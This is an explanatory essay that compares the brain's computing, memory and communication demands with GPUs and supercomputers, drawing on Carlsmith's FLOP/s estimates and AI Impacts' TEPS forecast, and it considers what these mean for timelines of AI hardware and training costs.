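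Even this saving is partly illusory, because noise degrades signals well before it stops them from arriving. A simulated axon 0.2 micrometres in diameter produced about one false impulse per second, and the timing of real impulses became less exact as they travelled. Fewer than 1% of impulses failed to arrive, but an impulse that carried about 3.5 bits where it started carried only 2.6 bits 2 millimetres further on.

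Another problem with thin axons is that the mitochondria that supply their energy do not shrink in proportion. *Mitochondria delay action potential propagation* (2025) measured canary axons 0.2 to 0.7 micrometres wide and found that mitochondria fill a larger share of the thinner axons. In the paper's model, the largest mitochondria locally slow a passing impulse to about half its speed.

Axons can compensate for some effects of size. In *Axons compensate for biophysical constraints of variable size*, Brunner, Arszovszki and colleagues (2024) recorded from small axons in slices of rat brain. The impulse kept the same shape even where the diameter varied tenfold, partly because the thinner stretches have more potassium channels of one type. This result doesn't show whether axons also compensate for false impulses or lost timing.

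The evidence for the figure of 0.1 micrometres still comes mainly from simulations, because it is hard to record from inside such thin fibres. The figure agrees with the thinnest axons that anatomists have found in many species. But the simulated axons were smooth cylinders, and *Membrane mechanics dictate axonal pearls-on-a-string morphology and function* (2024) describes thin axons that look like strings of beads. In that paper's simulations, the spacing of sodium channels affects the speed of an impulse in a beaded axon but not in a cylindrical one. The beads might also change the noise limit.

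## Estimating brain-equivalent computing power by communication

Carlsmith (2020) made one of the most detailed estimates of brain-equivalent FLOP/s in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed below 10%. Both figures are budgets that should be large enough, and the minimum may be lower because a computer may have more efficient ways to do the same tasks.

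For all his numbers, he assumes that the computer has enough memory, and moves data fast enough, to make full use of its arithmetic circuits. He states this assumption and warns readers not to infer from a FLOP/s figure which machines could match a brain. One of his examples is Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation, which would have needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store its synapses. Izhikevich did not have that much, so he regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

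### Counting operations

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the operations it would take to model the brain's parts in enough detail to do the brain's tasks. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 impulses per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second, or the same number of FLOP/s at one operation per event. Allowing up to 100 operations per event, to cover learning and processing inside dendrites, raises the upper end to 10^17 FLOP/s.

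Learning is one of the largest uncertainties. If a model had to update every synapse every millisecond, instead of only when an impulse arrives, each operation in the update would add 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. He still finds the arguments for smaller budgets stronger, because neurons are noisy and partly redundant, and evolution had to work with slow, unreliable parts that engineers can avoid.

Another approach starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, which has about a million output cells. He assumed ten edge or motion detections per cell per second and 100 calculations per detection, or 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is 1,000 to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, volume, synapses or energy, so it would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second.

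Newer neural networks that predict the impulses of retinal cells suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up these retina estimates gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives these numbers little weight because the networks may be much larger than they need to be.

He also made an estimate by comparing the visual cortex with a program that classifies images. This required difficult guesses about how much of the cortex does similar work and how much larger the program would have to be to match human vision. His estimates range from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

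The Landauer limit implies that a computer that erases at least one bit per operation could perform at most 7 × 10^21 operations per second on the brain's 20 watts. The brain could in principle exceed this rate by computing without erasing bits. But one impulse in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 times the thermal energy kT, so the brain seems unlikely to exceed it.

### Inferring arithmetic from communication

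Carlsmith discusses a communication method only briefly, mainly to encourage others to develop it. In its simplest version, if two computers are about equally good at moving data and we cannot compare their arithmetic directly, our best guess is that they are about equally good at arithmetic too. This is because the skill that went into one part of a computer's design probably also went into the other.

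Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, roughly estimated that the brain moves 10^9 bytes per second over long distances and 10^11 between neurons and their near neighbours, assuming about 10 bits per impulse. Nvidia's V100, a GPU from 2017, moves 3 × 10^11 bytes per second to other chips and 10^12 to and from its memory. Since the V100 moves more data in both cases, the brain's computing power should be no greater than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

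But a V100 has only about 3 × 10^10 bytes of memory. If each synapse stores one byte, storing a brain's synapses would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together could perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The rule's estimates therefore differ by a factor of at least 3,000, depending on whether we match the two machines by communication or by memory. The rule works only for machines with a similar balance of resources, which a brain and a GPU do not have.

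A better version would estimate how much performance a designer gains from a little more communication or a little more arithmetic. If the brain did the equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s with as little communication as Christiano estimates, it would probably have worked better had evolution devoted fewer resources to computation and more to wiring. That would count against very high estimates of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith is cautious about this argument because the best balance differs between tasks and has changed over time in computers, and because evolution faces different constraints from engineers. He had not checked the numbers closely and put little weight on them.

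### The brain in traversed edges per second

Grace's proposal to compare brains and computers in TEPS rests on a 2015 estimate in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*. The unit comes from the Graph500 benchmark, in which a computer builds a huge random graph, picks a starting node and finds all its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every node it can. Its score is the number of links in the part of the graph it reached, divided by the time the search took. The links lead to unpredictable places in memory and on other machines, so the score depends mostly on how fast the computer can fetch and send data.

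For the brain, each synapse counts as a link and each synaptic event as one traversal:

TEPS = number of synapses × average impulses per second

Multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 impulses per second gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). Christiano's estimate of 10^11 bytes per second is far lower because he counted each impulse once, rather than once for every synapse it reaches along the axon.

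Firing rate causes most of the spread. Lennie's energy budget implies 0.16 impulses per second, near the bottom of the range. Howarth and colleagues assumed 4 per second, which would double the upper estimate to about 1.3 × 10^15. A simulation could lower the count by a factor of two to ten by skipping the 50 to 90% of events in which the synapse releases no transmitter.

The calculation also treats an impulse as equivalent to one step in a graph search. An impulse might carry more information through its exact timing, but doubling the precision of the timing adds only one bit. AI Impacts reports that one author expected this to change the result less than twofold.

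The shape of the graph matters too. Counting links in both directions, a node in the benchmark has 32 on average, and a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 by the same estimate. AI Impacts argues that the total number of links matters more than the number per node, and that random graphs are probably an especially hard case. A brain should be easier, because its connections are mostly short, which would let a computer keep much of the traffic within one chip.

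The benchmark is also too easy because once a search has reached a node, it can ignore all other links to that node, although the score still counts them. Several programs on Graph500's list use this shortcut. A simulated neuron has to add up all its inputs, so a computer that matches a brain's TEPS score might deliver far fewer impulses than the brain does.

### The forecast of $100 an hour

In late 2014 the best machine on the list was Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, slightly above the low estimate for the brain. At $0.26 per hour for a billion TEPS, matching the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts expected prices to fall tenfold every four years and the cost to drop below $100 an hour between about 2022 and 2029, but called the forecast highly uncertain.

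The record has since risen about 17-fold. In June 2025 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku led Graph500's list with 2.0 × 10^14 TEPS, using 152,064 nodes. In November 2025 Nvidia took first place with 4.1 × 10^14, using 8,192 H100s in a commercial data centre. Each H100 therefore contributed about 5 × 10^10 TEPS. The table applies that rate to the brain and uses the 2024 rental price of $3.50 per H100-hour.

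| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TEPS of the brain | 1.8 × 10^13 | 6.4 × 10^14 |
| H100s needed | 360 | 12,800 |
| Cost per hour, 2015 | $4,700 | $170,000 |
| Cost per hour with H100s | about $1,260 | about $45,000 |
| Cost per hour in late 2025 if the forecast trend had held | about $11 | about $400 |

The price per TEPS has fallen less than fourfold, while the trend predicted a fall of more than 400-fold. Finding a cheaper rental would not make up the difference. For the low estimate to cost $100 an hour, an H100 would have to rent for 28 cents an hour, and for the high estimate, less than one cent. The forecast was for the low estimate to fall to $100 an hour in about 2022, and the high estimate by 2029, so only the second prediction could still come true on time.

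Part of the explanation is probably that people who rent H100s pay for arithmetic circuits that a graph search hardly uses. Performance also depends heavily on the size of the graph. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, lists a single server that reached 1.8 × 10^12 TEPS while drawing 83 watts. That matches the TEPS of 37 of the H100s in the record run, and ten such servers would match the low estimate for the brain. But the server searched a graph with only about a billion links, and the brain has roughly 200,000 times as many synapses.

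Nvidia's graph had 35 trillion links, still only a ninth to a fifth as many as the brain has. The cost therefore depends on how well one could divide a brain into blocks with little traffic between them. It might be close to what the forecast predicted if nearly all the traffic stayed inside small blocks, but even the H100 figures would be too low if the traffic were as scattered as in a random graph.

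The same record undermines a shortcut for converting TEPS to FLOP/s. Eight supercomputers that AI Impacts examined had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS, a ratio that would put the brain at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. In the new record, the ratio is about 20,000 using the H100's peak on 16-bit numbers, which would put the brain at 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP/s. Some of the increase comes from using shorter numbers than supercomputer rankings do. The brain hasn't changed, so the difference between the two estimates comes from the computers and how their FLOP/s are counted.

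### A machine sized by each resource

We can instead estimate how many accelerators one brain-like system would need for each resource separately. We use the accelerator from the earlier example, which performs 5 × 10^15 operations per second and reads 8 terabytes per second from memory, and assume it has 288 gigabytes of memory.

| Resource | Amount for one brain | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10^15 FLOP/s | 0.2 |
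| Memory capacity | 10^14 synapses of one byte each | about 350 |
| Memory reads, neatly packed | one byte per synaptic event | 2 to 80 |
| Memory reads, fully scattered | 32 bytes per synaptic event | 72 to 2,560 |

Memory capacity is the limit unless reads are badly scattered. The accelerator can read its entire memory 28 times per second, but the average synapse receives an impulse only 0.1 to 2 times per second. A brain has much more storage than an accelerator but uses each part of it rarely. With 350 accelerators, the arithmetic circuits would do useful work about 0.06% of the time. A machine built for this purpose would use slower, cheaper memory.

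Reads become the limit when firing rates are high and the data is spread out. Memory chips deliver data in blocks, often of 32 bytes or more, so reading a single byte means fetching the whole block. Storing all of a neuron's outgoing synapses side by side solves this on one chip, because each impulse requires reading one long row. But 10^14 synapses among 86 billion neurons is about 1,200 each. If a neuron's targets are scattered at random over 350 chips, each chip holds only three or four of its synapses, and most of every block is wasted. The estimate also leaves out updating the receiving neurons, which takes further reads and writes.

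One byte per synapse is a low figure. It can hold a connection's strength, which Carlsmith puts at 5 bits or more, but not the identity of the neurons that the connection joins. An address that can identify any one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits. Adding an address to each synapse raises the number of accelerators to about 1,950, although shorter codes are possible if most connections are local. Storing Izhikevich's 10,000 terabytes would take about 35,000 accelerators.

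Impulses also have to travel between chips. At 0.1 to 2 impulses per second each, the brain's neurons fire 9 to 170 billion times per second in total. With random connections, 96% of the chips would contain at least one target of a given neuron, so each impulse would have to go to nearly every chip. Each chip would then receive 40 to 800 gigabytes of addresses per second. InfiniBand, at 50 gigabytes per second, could carry only the low end of this, and the H100's NVLink could carry about half of the high end.

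If each impulse had to reach only ten other chips, the traffic would fall to between 1 and 23 gigabytes per second, which InfiniBand can handle. Deciding which neurons share a chip is a version of the component placement problem, and a good solution would reduce memory reads as well as messages. Latency is less of a concern because a message takes microseconds, and the simulation would have about a millisecond for each step.

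### Many copies of one brain

An operator who runs many copies of the same system can store the synapses once for all of them. Each copy must still store its neurons' current state, which takes 344 gigabytes at four bytes per neuron, slightly more than one accelerator holds. For 1,000 copies, storage takes about 1,550 accelerators, or 1.5 per copy instead of 350.

Memory reads then become the limit, at 2 to 80 accelerators per copy. Batching helps less here than with a conventional language model, where every token for every user requires every weight. Because neurons fire rarely, the copies would seldom read the same synapses at the same moment. Suppose each neuron fires once per second, independently in each copy, and the machine works in steps of a millisecond. Sharing reads would then save only 37% of them with 1,000 copies, and 90% with 10,000.

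Sharing also works only while the copies have identical synapses. Copies that learned separately would each need their own 350 accelerators, unless the changes were small enough to store as a short list of differences. Today's AI models avoid this problem because their weights stay fixed while they run.

### Copying the brain or matching its work

FLOP/s estimates greatly understate the hardware needed to run a single brain-like system. In the example, storage needs about 1,700 times as many accelerators as arithmetic does. This follows from the numbers Carlsmith uses and does not contradict his conclusion, because he deliberately set memory and communication aside.

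But an AI system does not have to store or move as much data as a brain does. For example, a language model might have a trillion one-byte weights, use 100 billion of them per token and write 80 tokens per second for one user. It would perform 1.6 × 10^13 operations per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and read 8 × 10^12 bytes per second, a little under half of the lowest estimate for the brain. It would have 1% as many weights as the brain has synapses, and they would fit in the memory of four accelerators. Models of this size or smaller already write software, translate and do much other work that used to need a person.

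These models do not yet do everything a brain does, and the missing 99% may matter for some of it. People learn to speak from far less language than a model reads in training, and they keep learning afterwards. A large store of rarely used, changeable synapses might make that possible, or it might exist because the brain's components are noisy and need redundancy. Nobody knows which, but the success of much smaller models is evidence against treating the number of synapses as a requirement for human-level work in general. The larger figures are right for emulating a particular brain, because that means reproducing the connections themselves.

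### Consequences for timeline forecasts

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil based their forecasts of human-level AI largely on when hardware would equal the brain. Measured by arithmetic speed, that date has passed. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a V100, with 10^14 FLOP/s, cost about $10,000, and that Fugaku, with 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, cost about $1 billion. Requiring hardware to match the brain's memory and communication as well does not delay parity much for the largest machines. Graph500 lists Fugaku with 4,900 terabytes of memory, almost 50 times what 10^14 one-byte synapses would need, and its TEPS score is within the range estimated for the brain.

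The choice of resource affects when such a system becomes cheap. If hardware prices halve every two years, a 1,700-fold higher cost delays reaching any given price by about 21 years. That delay matters for forecasts that depend on AI workers costing less than human ones, but not for forecasts only of whether some laboratory could run such a system.

The cost of training a model matters more here than the cost of running it. Open Philanthropy wanted Carlsmith's estimate partly as an input to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when developers could afford to train various kinds of AI system. To get from FLOP/s to the cost of training, a forecaster needs the model's size, which depends on how often the model uses each weight. At two operations per use, 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for 6 × 10^12 weights if the system uses each one 80 times per second, like the language model above with all its weights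 active. If it uses each weight once per second, roughly as a brain does, the same 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for 5 × 10^14 weights.

With 20 tokens per weight and 6 operations per weight per token, training a model with N weights takes 120 × N² operations. The smaller model needs about 5 × 10^27, which is below the point where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect communication between H100 servers to make training inefficient. The larger one needs 3 × 10^31, which is beyond their latency wall. Both models are compatible with the same estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. The 20-token rule comes from language models that use every weight for every token, and a sparse, brain-like system might learn from much less data. The larger figure is therefore more useful as an illustration of how much depends on the assumption than as an estimate of what such a system would need.

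Estimates of how many AI workers a data centre could run vary just as widely. A data centre with 700,000 H100s would match the computing power of the largest one Epoch AI knows of. It could perform enough arithmetic to run 690,000 systems at 10^15 FLOP/s each, but with 80 gigabytes of memory per H100, it could store only 560 separate brains of 10^14 bytes. If groups of copies shared their synapses, memory reads would limit it to around 20,000 copies, assuming one impulse per synapse per second. For AI systems that resemble today's language models, a forecaster can measure how many users an accelerator serves instead of relying on comparisons with the brain.
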